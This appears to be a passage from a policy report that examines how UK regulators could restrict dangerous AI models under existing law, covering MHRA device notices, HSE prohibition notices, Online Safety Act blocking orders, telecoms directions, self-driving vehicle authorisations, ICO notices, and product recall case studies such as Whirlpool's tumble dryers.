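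A manufacturer must notify its approved body of a change to a certified device, and may need reassessment, only if the change is "significant" or "substantial". The MHRA calls the rules for identifying such changes fragmented and dated. Much of the guidance is old, and many manufacturers look instead to newer EU guidance written for different rules. Approved bodies are still deciding how to handle AI case by case.

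The size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether a device needs reassessment. DeepX AI, a tool that sorts skin lesions for possible cancer, could stop asking a clinician to confirm its results. The model would stay the same, but the tool's risks and even its legal class might change. By contrast, Panakeia, which makes a tool for examining bowel cancer samples, improved its model with better-checked data but kept the same purpose, clinical claims and risk class. The company's case study treated this as an update that current rules could in principle accommodate, but asked for clearer guidance on when such an improvement requires reassessment.

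Several small updates can also add up to a new kind of product. Numan, a weight-loss treatment company, presented an AI assistant whose features each looked low-risk. Workshop participants began to see it as a medical device once it combined a long-term memory of the user with clinical test results and advice tailored to a condition. The MHRA tells makers of note-taking tools that each time they change the product, they should reconsider whether the device rules apply.

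Makers of devices built on someone else's frontier model also do not control all the changes to their devices. Companies in the Airlock said that third-party models can evolve in ways that are difficult to trace to a particular update. If a hosted model's developer replaces the checkpoint behind its API, a medical device may behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. A device maker can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of an open-weight model, but the MHRA warned in 2023 that manufacturers may be unable to get the development records they need for open-source models.

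One proposed solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer and the approved body agree in advance which updates the manufacturer may make. The plan sets the limits of each kind of change, the tests it must pass, and how to return to the previous version if it fails. NHS England tried this with Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its plan covered changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring settings. Before a change could go ahead, the tool had to meet thresholds on measures such as how often it invented information and how completely it covered the patient's record. A human also had to approve the change.

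UK law had no formal provision for such plans during this phase of the Airlock. In May 2026 the MHRA (2026) published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations, which would introduce them. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, an approved body would have to approve the plan, and the manufacturer could then make changes within its scope without full recertification. The draft also contains explicit cybersecurity duties, according to *UK medical devices reform* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The plans would not be available for class I devices, because approved bodies do not oversee them.

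A change plan would make it easier to release ordinary updates and to lift a suspension. If a regulator and a developer had already agreed which tests a corrected model must pass, they would not have to negotiate them while the service was down. Safe Summarisation performs one task, so its maker can list the ways it might fail, but nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose model. A change plan would also be little help if a model showed a capability that nobody had expected.

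The device rules may change further. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. But the MHRA's 2026 Airlock report restates the main limit on the agency's authority, which does not cover products that do not qualify as medical devices.

### Prohibition notices for dangerous work

Section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector who believes an activity risks serious personal injury serve a prohibition notice ordering it to stop. The inspector does not have to show that anyone has broken the law or been injured, and can serve the notice before the activity begins if someone is likely to carry it out. HSE shares enforcement of the Act with local councils and the regulators for nuclear sites and railways.

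A prohibition notice must state the inspector's opinion and specify what creates the risk. If the inspector also believes that someone is breaching safety law, the notice must identify the provision and give reasons. It takes effect immediately if it says so, and otherwise at the end of a stated period. *Served with a Prohibition Notice*, by the law firm Gateley, says these notices usually take effect at once and appear on a public register.

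The person who receives the notice may resume the activity once they have remedied the matters it specifies. They can also appeal to a tribunal, according to *Enforcing health and safety*, a guide by Rushmoor Borough Council.

A prohibition notice applies to an activity and to the person who carries it on or controls it. If an inspector finds a dangerous crane on a building site, the notice stops that contractor from lifting with it, regardless of who built or owns the crane. An identical crane on another contractor's site can stay in use until an inspector serves a notice there too.

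This approach can handle software updates. Suppose a factory lets an AI agent control a metal press, and the agent starts the press while workers' hands are inside. An inspector could issue a notice prohibiting the factory from running the press under the agent's control. The notice would still apply if the developer updated the model, because it would cover the way of working rather than a particular version. The inspector would need to avoid tying the notice to one software fault. Otherwise, the factory could let the agent run the press again once that fault was fixed, even if the update had introduced another.

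Under section 25 of the Act, inspectors can also seize an "article or substance" and make it harmless, including by destroying it. They must have found it in premises that they have power to enter, and have reasonable cause to believe that it is a cause of imminent danger of serious personal injury. Afterwards they must write and sign a report and give copies to a responsible person at the premises and to the owner. A computer that controls dangerous machinery could well be such an article. It is much less certain that a file of model weights would be one, considered separately from the machine that stores it.

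Inspectors also have a slower way to act against a company that supplies equipment for use at work, which is to serve an improvement notice ordering it to correct a breach of safety law. Antrobus, Atkins and colleagues point out in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that such a notice could in effect stop the supply of a product that breaches section 6 of the 1974 Act, which places duties on those who make and supply articles for use at work. To use one against an AI developer, an inspector would have to show that a model was an article and that the developer had breached a duty, neither of which is required for a prohibition notice.

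### Product recall, device notices and prohibition notices compared

| | Consumer product recall notice | MHRA suspension or safety notice | HSE prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the order | A product already in consumers' hands | A medical device, including software with a medical purpose | An activity covered by workplace safety law |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that the product is dangerous, and no lesser order would be enough | The authority considers that restricting the device may be necessary (suspension) or is necessary (safety notice) to protect health or safety | An inspector's opinion that the activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury |
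| Speed | Ten days' warning, unless a serious risk needs urgent action | No prior consultation for a suspension notice; the recipient can respond before a safety notice unless the need is urgent | Immediate, if the notice declares so |
| Addressee | A person able to organise the recall, usually the producer or distributor | Any person whose supply or conduct the authority needs to restrict | The person who carries on or controls the activity |
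| Route to lifting it | Appeal to a court, or a change by the authority | Suspension ends within six months; the authority can revoke either notice, or a court can set it aside | Remedy the matters in the notice, or appeal to a tribunal |

### The hosted example

If the foreign developer in the hosted example has made no medical claims for its model, the MHRA cannot serve a notice against it, even though the model's ability to break into hospital networks could endanger patients. The MHRA's powers cover only the availability of medical devices, so it could act on a hospital monitor that was vulnerable to such an attack, but not on the model used to carry it out.

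The MHRA would have more power if a British company had built a diagnostic device on the model. It could suspend the device while someone checked whether the newly discovered ability put patients at risk. The company might then move its device to another model and ask permission to resume supply. The Act allows the MHRA to serve a safety notice on "a person", so the MHRA could perhaps also order the frontier developer to stop providing its model for that device. But the order could go no further than necessary to restrict the device.

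A frontier developer could bring its product within the MHRA's powers by advertising it for diagnosis. The MHRA could then order the developer to stop supplying it in Great Britain. The developer's easiest response would be to remove the diagnostic feature and the advertising and keep selling the same model as a general assistant, which would leave the model's ability to break into networks unchanged. A disclaimer alone would not take the product outside the MHRA's powers, but a real change of purpose probably would.

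UK rules still apply to a medical product hosted on servers abroad, but they are harder to enforce. The government recognised in the MHRA's *Chapter 10 Software as a Medical Device* that websites hosted in other countries can supply device software to people in the UK. An overseas manufacturer may have a UK responsible person who acts as a contact for the MHRA. That person can receive reports and supply documents, but probably cannot shut down an overseas server.

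HSE can act whether or not the model has a medical purpose, but only on activities the 1974 Act covers. The developer runs the service abroad, and the Act applies outside Great Britain only to certain kinds of work, mainly offshore, such as on oil platforms. An inspector would therefore have to look for British organisations that use the model in dangerous ways. The Act's duties protect members of the public as well as staff, so if a hospital let an agent adjust patients' drug pumps, the inspector could stop that use the same day.

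Most British customers do not use the model for dangerous work. A bank's customer assistant does not put anyone at risk of serious injury merely because a criminal could use the same model to attack a hospital. The criminal's activity creates that risk, but an inspector is unlikely to know who the criminal is, and even less likely to be able to treat the attack as work covered by safety law.

The case would be easier to argue if the developer ran the model in a British data centre, because an inspector could then identify an activity in Great Britain and a company in control of it. The inspector would still have to argue that running the model involves a risk of serious personal injury because some customers might use it to attack hospitals or power stations. Section 22 does not expressly exclude harm that depends on a customer's crime, but a tribunal could well find the connection too remote.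 Theft of data or money would not count, however large the loss. Even if the tribunal upheld the notice, the developer could move the service to servers abroad and continue to supply its British customers.

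## Powers over online services, telecoms equipment and self-driving vehicles

A workplace inspector can stop dangerous work in Britain but can do little about a developer that serves British customers from abroad. Parliament has legislated on remote or changeable technology in other fields. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets a court cut British users off from a foreign website. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister order a foreign supplier's equipment out of British phone networks. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a car's permission to drive itself revocable, and the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) order an organisation to stop using people's data.

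| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Who must obey | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service restriction order (Online Safety Act) | A continuing breach of the Act by a regulated online service | A court, if Ofcom applies | Payment firms, search engines, social networks, advertising firms | The service loses income and visibility in the UK |
| Access restriction order (Online Safety Act) | The same, if a service restriction order has not prevented significant harm or probably would not | A court, if Ofcom applies | Internet providers and app stores | UK users struggle to reach the service |
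| Designated vendor direction (Telecommunications (Security) Act) | The minister considers it necessary for national security, and proportionate | The Secretary of State | UK telecoms operators | Operators stop installing a supplier's products, or remove them |
| Suspension or withdrawal of authorisation (Automated Vehicles Act) | The vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test, or the company fails to meet its obligations | The Secretary of State | The company responsible for the vehicle's driving | The vehicle may no longer legally drive itself |
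| Enforcement notice (Data Protection Act) | A breach of data protection law | The ICO | The organisation using the data, sometimes including one abroad | The organisation changes or stops what it does with the data |

### Restriction orders under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom needs a court order to block a website. In England and Wales, the High Court or a county court can make the order. Ofcom informs the Secretary of State only after the court has made it.

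Ofcom normally investigates a suspected breach, sends the company a provisional decision, considers its reply and then makes a final decision. In that decision, it can require specific steps and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). If the company disobeys the decision or does not pay the fine, and the breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court for a restriction order. It can go to court earlier if the company would probably ignore a decision, or if the risk to people in the UK makes waiting inappropriate. The court can act without warning the company, and section 145 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* provides for interim orders.

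A service restriction order can bind any business that "facilitates the provision of the regulated service", directly or indirectly. The court can make a payment firm or an advertising network withdraw from the service, even if this means ending a contract. A cloud company that rents out the machines a model runs on would seem to fit the description, so a court could perhaps order it to stop supporting the model's British users. However, the Act's examples do not include hosting, and the cloud company might not be able to separate British users' requests from everyone else's.

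An access restriction order blocks users' access to the service. Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it can bind anyone, in the UK or abroad, who is able to "withdraw, adapt or manipulate" a facility through which UK users reach the service. The court must find the order proportionate and take account of the rights of the users who would lose access. The order must have an end date and, so far as possible, must affect only UK users and not interfere with their access to other internet services.

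These orders deal with model updates better than product safety notices do, because they identify a service and its provider. If the developer updated the model behind its chatbot, the order would still apply. The court can also restrict only part of a service, such as its image generator. But an internet provider usually cannot see which feature someone is using over an encrypted connection, so a partial restriction would be hard to carry out without the developer's help.

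### What Ofcom could not do about Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. In early January 2026, people were using Grok's account on Musk's social network, X, to produce and share undressed images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the account from producing intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

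Ofcom had much less power over Grok's own app and website. On 3 February Ofcom explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act does regulate a chatbot, it generally covers an image made without an internet search only if the image is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot.

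The same model could therefore produce the same illegal image in two places, but Ofcom could act in only one. Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service", and it could examine only whether xAI had adequate age checks to stop children from accessing pornography. Without a breach, Ofcom also had no grounds to ask a court to block the standalone service over those images, however much harm they did.

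The Act covers some AI companies. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) records that, in the same week as the X investigation, Ofcom opened another into Novi, which runs the AI companion service Joi.com. But whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on features such as web search and sharing, which have little to do with how dangerous the underlying model is.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. In the UK, discussions with the company led to changes to the standalone service. Ofcom opened its investigation in January 2026 and said in October that the company had since blocked people from using the service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes. The company later stopped anyone with a UK internet address from using Grok's image generator for pornography.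 A developer can evidently restrict one capability in one country while keeping the rest of the service running.

It is less clear how well the restrictions worked. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters had found Grok continued to generate sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

Ofcom's investigation into X had not reached even a provisional decision by mid-October, nine months after it began. Ofcom had warned that investigations typically take months, and that the law "sets a high bar" for blocking a site. Nine months would be far too long to wait if a model could break into hospital networks. Ofcom could try to go to court sooner, but it would still need evidence that the developer had broken a duty under the Act.

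### How ministers responded

On 16 February the UK government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. Two weeks later it proposed an amendment to what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Explaining the change in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledged the Online Safety Act's "uneven application to generative AI services".

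The amendment added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. It lets ministers make regulations that bring unregulated chatbots within the Act and give Ofcom enforcement powers over them. The regulations can cover foreign services that people in the UK can use, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that illegal AI content on the service creates a material risk of significant harm to those people. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the power also covers the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", a list of crimes that the Act treats as especially serious. Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect.

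Critics objected to giving ministers so much power to rewrite an Act through regulations, because Parliament can accept or reject these but cannot amend them. In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026), Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, called the amendment "a partial solution". She said that because it was attached to a crime bill, rules made under it have to concern illegal activity, although chatbots can also cause addiction and damage mental health.

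Her criticism applies to dangerous capabilities too. A model's ability to break into networks is not illegal content, and the list of priority offences that Parliament passed in 2023 covers crimes such as terrorism, fraud and child abuse but not computer hacking. Ministers can add offences through secondary legislation, so they could add hacking, bring the remaining chatbots within the Act, and give developers a duty to reduce the risk that criminals use their models to hack. A developer that breached this duty could face a restriction order. But a developer with a reasonably good classifier might be complying even if a few determined attackers got past it.

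Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that the 2026 Act also created offences aimed at AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material, and that these offences apply to both individuals and companies. Prosecutors can use them without first deciding whether a chatbot is a search service. But the offences deal with particular kinds of image generator, and the model in the hosted example also has many lawful uses.

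By November 2026 ministers had still not imposed the promised duties. Ofcom said in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* that some chatbots remained outside the Act and that the government "plans to introduce" duties on illegal harms. In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had promised in *Growing up in the online world* (2026) to keep under-18s away from sexualised chatbots, with further regulations within a year. These measures would not address an adult using a chatbot to attack a computer network.

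### Blocking the hosted example

Ofcom could not obtain an access restriction order against the hosted model today merely because testers had found that it could break into networks. If the chatbot searches the web, the Online Safety Act probably covers its search function, but the developer would not breach a duty simply by offering a model that can break into networks.

If ministers had made the necessary regulations and the developer had ignored them, Ofcom would first have to consider a service restriction order. Such an order could reduce the developer's income by stopping payments from British customers, but people could still use the free version. If Ofcom could show that the order would not prevent significant harm, the court could order internet providers to block the chatbot's web addresses and app stores to remove its app. People who had already installed the app would keep it,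 but it would stop working over a connection that blocked the developer's servers.

The court would then have to weigh the danger against the disruption an order would cause. Ofcom's research found that 64% of adults in Great Britain had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, so an order against a popular one could affect millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Ofcom would need strong evidence that the danger to people in the UK justified this disruption and that blocking the chatbot would reduce the danger.

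Blocking the chatbot would not necessarily stop a British business from using the model in its own product. For example, customers using a bank's assistant connect only to the bank's server, which then contacts the developer's API. If that server is in Britain, its internet provider could block the API, provided the order covered it, but if the server is in Ireland, its connection to the developer does not pass through a British internet provider.

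Ofcom could argue that the bank's assistant is a facility through which people reach the model, and ask the court to bind the bank. But Ofcom must identify each business it wants the order to bind and provide evidence about its role. This might be feasible for a few large companies but not for thousands of small ones. A cloud company that resells the model presents another difficulty because it may serve the model from the same internet addresses as unrelated services, which the Act requires courts to avoid disrupting where possible.

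Individuals can get around a block even more easily with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country. The British internet provider sees an encrypted connection to the VPN, and the user appears to the developer to be in, say, the Netherlands. A VPN can also defeat a developer's own restriction on UK addresses, such as the one on Grok.

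A VPN company could perhaps count as the provider of an access facility, because it could block the model's addresses on its own servers. The Act allows orders against businesses abroad, but a British court would find it much harder to enforce one against a small foreign VPN company than against a British broadband provider. The government was reviewing limits on VPN use in early 2026, according to Help Net Security's *UK sets course for stricter AI chatbot regulation*, and in July it promised measures to stop children from getting around age limits. Needing a VPN to reach a chatbot is unlikely to deter someone who intends to attack a hospital.

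The developer might also choose to withdraw from the UK. In October 2025 Ofcom reported that some sites had blocked British users instead of adopting the safety measures it wanted. When a site that hosts harmful images does this, most people in Britain can no longer see them there. If a model helps criminals attack networks, its withdrawal or an access restriction order would protect Britain much less, because attackers abroad could still use it.

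### Removing Huawei equipment from phone networks

Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, the Secretary of State can designate a supplier and then direct British telecoms operators to limit or stop their use of its goods, services or facilities. The minister must consider the direction necessary for national security and its requirements proportionate, but does not have to prove that the supplier has broken the law or that its products have caused harm. An operator that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of its relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach.

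Ministers used the power against Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer whose equipment was already in use throughout British networks. In July 2020 they announced that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027. The government had no statutory power to enforce this until the Act passed in November 2021, and it issued the formal directions to 35 operators in October 2022.

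The directions set deadlines according to risk. Operators had to stop installing new Huawei 5G equipment immediately, remove the company's equipment from sites important to national security by January 2023, and remove it from the core of their networks, where the most sensitive functions are, by the end of that year. They could keep some equipment in less sensitive parts of their networks for longer. Ministers had planned an earlier deadline for the core but extended it to avoid disrupting services.

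Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, forecast in the Commons in July 2020 that the restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years. Replacing equipment on thousands of masts is much more expensive than redirecting software's requests to a different AI model. But a business that has built its software around a particular model would still need to test a replacement, especially if the software controls something important.

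For the hosted example, the main advantage of this approach is that the government can give orders to British companies without needing the foreign developer's cooperation. It can also start with the most dangerous uses, for instance telling hospitals and power companies to disconnect the model within days while giving other businesses months. The 2021 Act already covers services as well as equipment, so a minister could probably order phone companies to stop using a foreign AI model to run their networks. The Act gives no such power over hospitals or banks, although the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow national security directions to a wider group of organisations.

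An order of this kind would protect a phone network from a model operating inside it, but not from a criminal who used the same model to attack the network from outside.

### Withdrawing a self-driving vehicle's authorisation

The maker of a self-driving car can change how it drives by sending new software over the internet, much as an AI developer can replace a checkpoint. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle to drive itself if satisfied that it can do so safely and legally. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, and identifies a company responsible for how it drives.

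If the vehicle later fails the test, or the company does not meet its obligations, the Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. For example, if an update made a car misjudge cyclists on city streets, the Secretary of State could limit self-driving to motorways, suspend it until the company had corrected the fault, or end it. Owners would keep their cars, and could drive those with a steering wheel and pedals themselves.

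The company cannot avoid these powers by releasing another version of the software, because the vehicle must continue to pass the test whichever version it runs. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold information in certain circumstances, which should help the authorities learn of faults found after approval.

Because the full system is not yet operating, nobody can say how readily ministers would withdraw an authorisation from a popular vehicle. The government plans to start the system in the second half of 2027, with an earlier permit scheme for trials of self-driving passenger services from spring 2026.

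The Automated Vehicles Act has limits as a template for future legislation on frontier AI, because it relies on a permission that the authorities can withdraw, and developers need no permission to release a frontier model in the UK. Parliament could create a licence, but it would also need a standard for deciding when to withdraw it. The Act bases its standard on careful and competent human drivers. There is no equivalent for a general-purpose model, whose users may ask it to do almost anything.

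### Orders to stop using personal data

The ICO can serve an enforcement notice requiring an organisation that is breaching data protection law to take particular steps or to stop using personal data in a particular way. In urgent cases it can demand compliance after 24 hours. The ICO can fine an organisation that disobeys up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal.

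Such a notice could in effect stop a hosted model. Users' questions routinely contain information about themselves and other people, so a developer banned by the ICO from processing British users' conversations could hardly continue to serve them. An order about training data could go further. If the weights contain personal data, in the sense that the model can reproduce facts about identifiable people, running the model may itself count as processing that data. The developer might be unable to remove one person's information without retraining, and could have to withdraw the model in the meantime. Italy's regulator has used data protection law to order restrictions on chatbots.

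In October 2023, the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The ICO was concerned that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks, particularly for children. A final notice could have required Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had carried out an adequate assessment, but would not have stopped OpenAI's underlying model. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without issuing a final notice.

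Data protection law can apply to a company abroad if it offers services to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour, but enforcement can be slow. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting UK residents' images from the internet and delete those it held. A tribunal overturned the order in 2023, ruling that the company's activities were outside the ICO's jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal largely sided with the ICO.

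The ICO began investigating both X and xAI over Grok on 3 February 2026, the day Ofcom explained that it could not investigate the standalone service's illegal images. Unlike Ofcom's investigation, the ICO's covers how the companies developed Grok as well as how they deployed it. In other cases the ICO has relied on cooperation. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK in November, it agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting as the product develops, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). This could help the ICO notice when an update gives the agent access to new kinds of data.

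In the hosted example, the ICO would have to find a failure in how the developer used personal data before it could serve an enforcement notice on the developer. The model's ability to break into networks would not be enough, even if criminals used it to steal millions of medical records. The criminals would be responsible for misusing the records, and the developer might have handled its own users' data lawfully. In the downloadable example, the ICO could act against a British company that misused personal data with its copy, but data protection law does not apply to people who run a model at home for purely personal purposes.

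## How well recalls and prohibition notices have worked

UK authorities had no general power to order a recall of unsafe consumer goods until October 2005. In *Total recall?*, Peter Cartwright welcomed the new power but argued that the environment in which it would operate might make it hard to use well. *The General Product Safety Regulations 2005* make an ordered recall a last resort. In 2015, a fault in millions of tumble dryers showed how much voluntary action could achieve.

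### The Whirlpool tumble dryers

In early 2015 the American manufacturer Whirlpool found a fire risk in tumble dryers made by Indesit, which it had taken over the year before. Lint could collect around the seal at the back of the drum, fall onto the heater and ignite. OPSS's *BEIS Review of Whirlpool's Tumble Dryer Modification Programme* puts the number of affected machines at over 5 million. They dated from 2004 to 2015 and carried names such as Hotpoint, Indesit and Creda, so most owners would not have known of any connection to Whirlpool. MPs linked the defect to at least 750 fires since 2004, according to WiredGov's *Urgent action needed over ongoing risk from faulty electrical goods* (2018).

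Whirlpool reported the fault in August 2015 to Peterborough City Council, the local authority that advised it on regulation. The council assessed the risk as low and agreed to a voluntary campaign in which engineers would modify the dryers in people's homes. OPSS's *Whirlpool Tumble Dryers Review* records that the council did not use a formal power until January 2017, when it served a notice requiring Whirlpool to tell owners to unplug their dryers until they were modified or replaced. MPs later found that Whirlpool had told Australian customers to stop using the machines a year before it told British ones. Medical device manufacturers must now report and explain such differences, but consumer product manufacturers have no equivalent duty under the rules that apply to them.

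The campaign reached many people and then stalled. Whirlpool executives told MPs in July 2019 that the company had dealt with 1.7 million machines, but only 45,000 of those since November 2017. Another 80,000 owners had not answered 15 separate messages from the company, according to the evidence in the BEIS Committee's *The safety of electrical goods in the UK follow-up* (2019). (BEIS was the business department at the time.) In Whirlpool's own research, 19% of consumers surveyed knew about the repair but did not feel compelled to act.

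Owners who did ask for help often got the wrong safety advice or none. When OPSS staff posed as customers in May 2018, they got the correct advice in 11% of calls to Whirlpool and retailers combined, and in 29% of calls to Whirlpool alone. By June, Whirlpool gave the correct advice in 80% of calls, but the combined figure was still only 34%.

Nobody knew how many unmodified dryers were left. Whirlpool told MPs in 2017 that there were a million, and in 2019 it said 500,000. It had modified only 45,000 in between, and attributed most of the remaining fall to owners replacing old machines. Other estimates ran from 250,000 to 800,000. The campaign's success rate is just as uncertain. The 1.7 million machines are about 32% of the 5.3 million originally affected, while OPSS's review mentions 60%, which presumably leaves out dryers already thrown away. OPSS questioned whether even 60% was a success.

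The review, published in April 2019, found that modified dryers posed a low risk and that enforcement action was not yet appropriate, but it required Whirlpool to check its repairs better, monitor the risk and find new ways to reach owners. In *2019 Statement on Whirlpool Tumble Dryers*, the minister Kelly Tolhurst (2019) told the Commons that OPSS had judged the company's response inadequate and had informed Whirlpool on 4 June that it intended to serve a recall notice covering up to 800,000 dryers. Leigh Day's *Government announce Whirlpool tumble dryers are facing recall* quotes a lawyer for victims of appliance fires who believed that no regulator had previously forced a maker of large appliances into a full recall.

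Whirlpool eventually proposed its own recall, and the government accepted a revised version in July. Owners could now get a new dryer, delivered and installed free. OPSS also used its statutory power to demand information, and made Whirlpool report progress every week. The BEIS Committee's *Safety of Electrical Goods in the UK* (2020), which reproduces the government's account, says the company had fully resolved over 103,000 cases by early March 2020.

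Progress then slowed again. By October 2021, the date of the last figures in OPSS's *Whirlpool tumble dryer recall update*, 140,151 owners had come forward and 126,975 cases had been resolved, only about 24,000 more than 19 months earlier. The recall dealt with between 16% and 51% of the remaining dryers, depending on which estimate of their number is right. The figures come from Whirlpool, and OPSS did not verify them independently.

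The recall left out dryers that engineers had already modified, and there is conflicting evidence about how safe those were. Whirlpool's data showed fewer serious fires in modified machines than in unmodified ones. But the consumer group Which? tested 19 machines and found one in which lint was still building up, and 35 people told it about problems with modified dryers, including six fires. Jemma Spurr told MPs that she had waited 12 months for the repair and that her dryer caught fire anyway, with her children in the house. The reports to Which? can't give a failure rate, because the people who write in are the ones with problems. Whirlpool's data is also imperfect, since OPSS found that the company had classified some fires as "cause unknown" despite a clear indication of the cause.

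Whirlpool's next recall went much faster. In late October 2019 the company told OPSS about a possible fault in the door locks of some washing machines, and it announced a full recall on 17 December. By March 2020 it had resolved over 111,000 cases. The government credits OPSS's firmness over the dryers for this. This is plausible, but the government was defending its own regulator, and Whirlpool had also just been through two parliamentary inquiries.

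Cartwright's argument has held up well on both counts. The recall power was worth having, because Whirlpool offered free replacements only after OPSS threatened to use it. But the threat came almost four years after the company reported the fault, and for most of that time a city council was dealing with a multinational over millions of machines. The National Audit Office's *Protecting consumers from unsafe products* (2021) found that spending on trading standards in England had fallen by 39% in real terms over the 2010s. Of the 17 local services the NAO interviewed, 16 said limited capacity and competing priorities made it harder for them to intervene consistently.

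### How many recalled products come back

*Consumer voices on product recall* (2014), a report by the UK charity Electrical Safety First, says that recalls of electrical goods rarely succeed for more than 10% to 20% of items. Whirlpool compared itself with this sort of average when it told ITV News that it had done up to five times better than a typical UK recall (*Whirlpool criticised for trying to 'silence customers' over the fire risks*, 2019).

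Some recalls work far better. Kantar's *Historical Product Recall Case Study Research* (2021), commissioned by OPSS, examined recalls that industry experts and regulators had suggested as good examples. Addleshaw Goddard's *White goods safety* describes another, Samsung's recall of its Note 7 phone, which the company expected to cost more than $5 billion.

| Recall | Share returned or corrected | Limits of the figure |
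|---|---|---|
| UK electrical goods in general | 10–20% | A charity's estimate from 2014 |
| Whirlpool dryers, 2019–2021 | 16–51% of those left | Company data; nobody knows how many were left |
| A small electrical item, 2017 | 95% | Kantar chose it as a success |
| A retailer's own-brand tumble dryer | About 98% | Kantar chose it as a success |
| A heavy goods vehicle | Over 99% | Kantar chose it as a success |
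| Samsung Note 7 phones, worldwide | 96% | The company's own figure |

The own-brand dryer is the most useful comparison with Whirlpool's because the product and the danger were similar. The retailer had collected customers' contact details at the till, and it explored using payment records and banks to find people it could not otherwise reach. The seller of the small electrical item emailed every customer, whether or not they had agreed to receive emails, and paid for advertisements on social media. Both companies knew, or could find out, who many of their customers were.

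Most manufacturers don't know who owns their products. Electrical Safety First's technical director told MPs that people register only one in three electrical products, partly because they expect marketing in return. Owners also sell machines, give them away and leave them to relatives, so even a good list goes out of date. Products can also be hard to identify. London Fire Brigade staff on home safety visits could not easily work out a dryer's make and model about a quarter of the time.

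Recalls also depend on people acting on the notices they receive. Kantar found that consumers were less likely to respond when the risk seemed low, the product was cheap or the process took too long. *Insights into product recall effectiveness*, a government-commissioned study, tested different recall messages and found that people said they would respond sooner when the notice gave clear instructions in bullet points. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behaviour, but writing a clearer notice takes little effort.

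OPSS's *Your voice matters* (2026) reports that the share of people who took some action after a product safety problem rose from 75% to 90% over eight rounds of its survey, and that more people now register products. Awareness of recalls has fallen slightly, however. These findings don't provide a national return rate for recalled products, and in 2021 the National Audit Office could find no data on the overall scale of harm from unsafe products.

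### A recall of breathing machines

Medical device makers have stricter duties to watch for faults, but these do not guarantee a quick response. In June 2021 the Dutch company Philips began a worldwide field action on sleep apnoea machines and some ventilators, including many used by British patients. The foam that quietened the machines could break down, and patients might inhale the particles or gases. American inspectors later found that Philips had known about degrading foam since around October 2015, more than five and a half years before the field action began.

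The MHRA advised patients not to stop treatment without talking to their doctors, because for some, going without a machine was more dangerous than using a faulty one. Philips took years to make the millions of replacements and repair kits needed. It later reported that it had dealt with about 99% of the sleep machines for which it held complete registrations. As with the dryers, that figure excludes machines whose owners the company could not trace.

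The fault was in the hardware. If it had been in software on a server, Philips could have corrected every machine at once. But it probably wouldn't have done so before 2021, because most of the delay came before the company decided to act.

### Prohibition notices at work

HSE inspectors often use their power to stop dangerous work. In 2024–25 HSE issued over 4,400 enforcement notices, of which about 1,200 were prohibition notices, or more than three a day. That was down from about 1,800 prohibition notices the year before, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The fall does not by itself show that work became safer, since HSE may have inspected less or chosen different sites.

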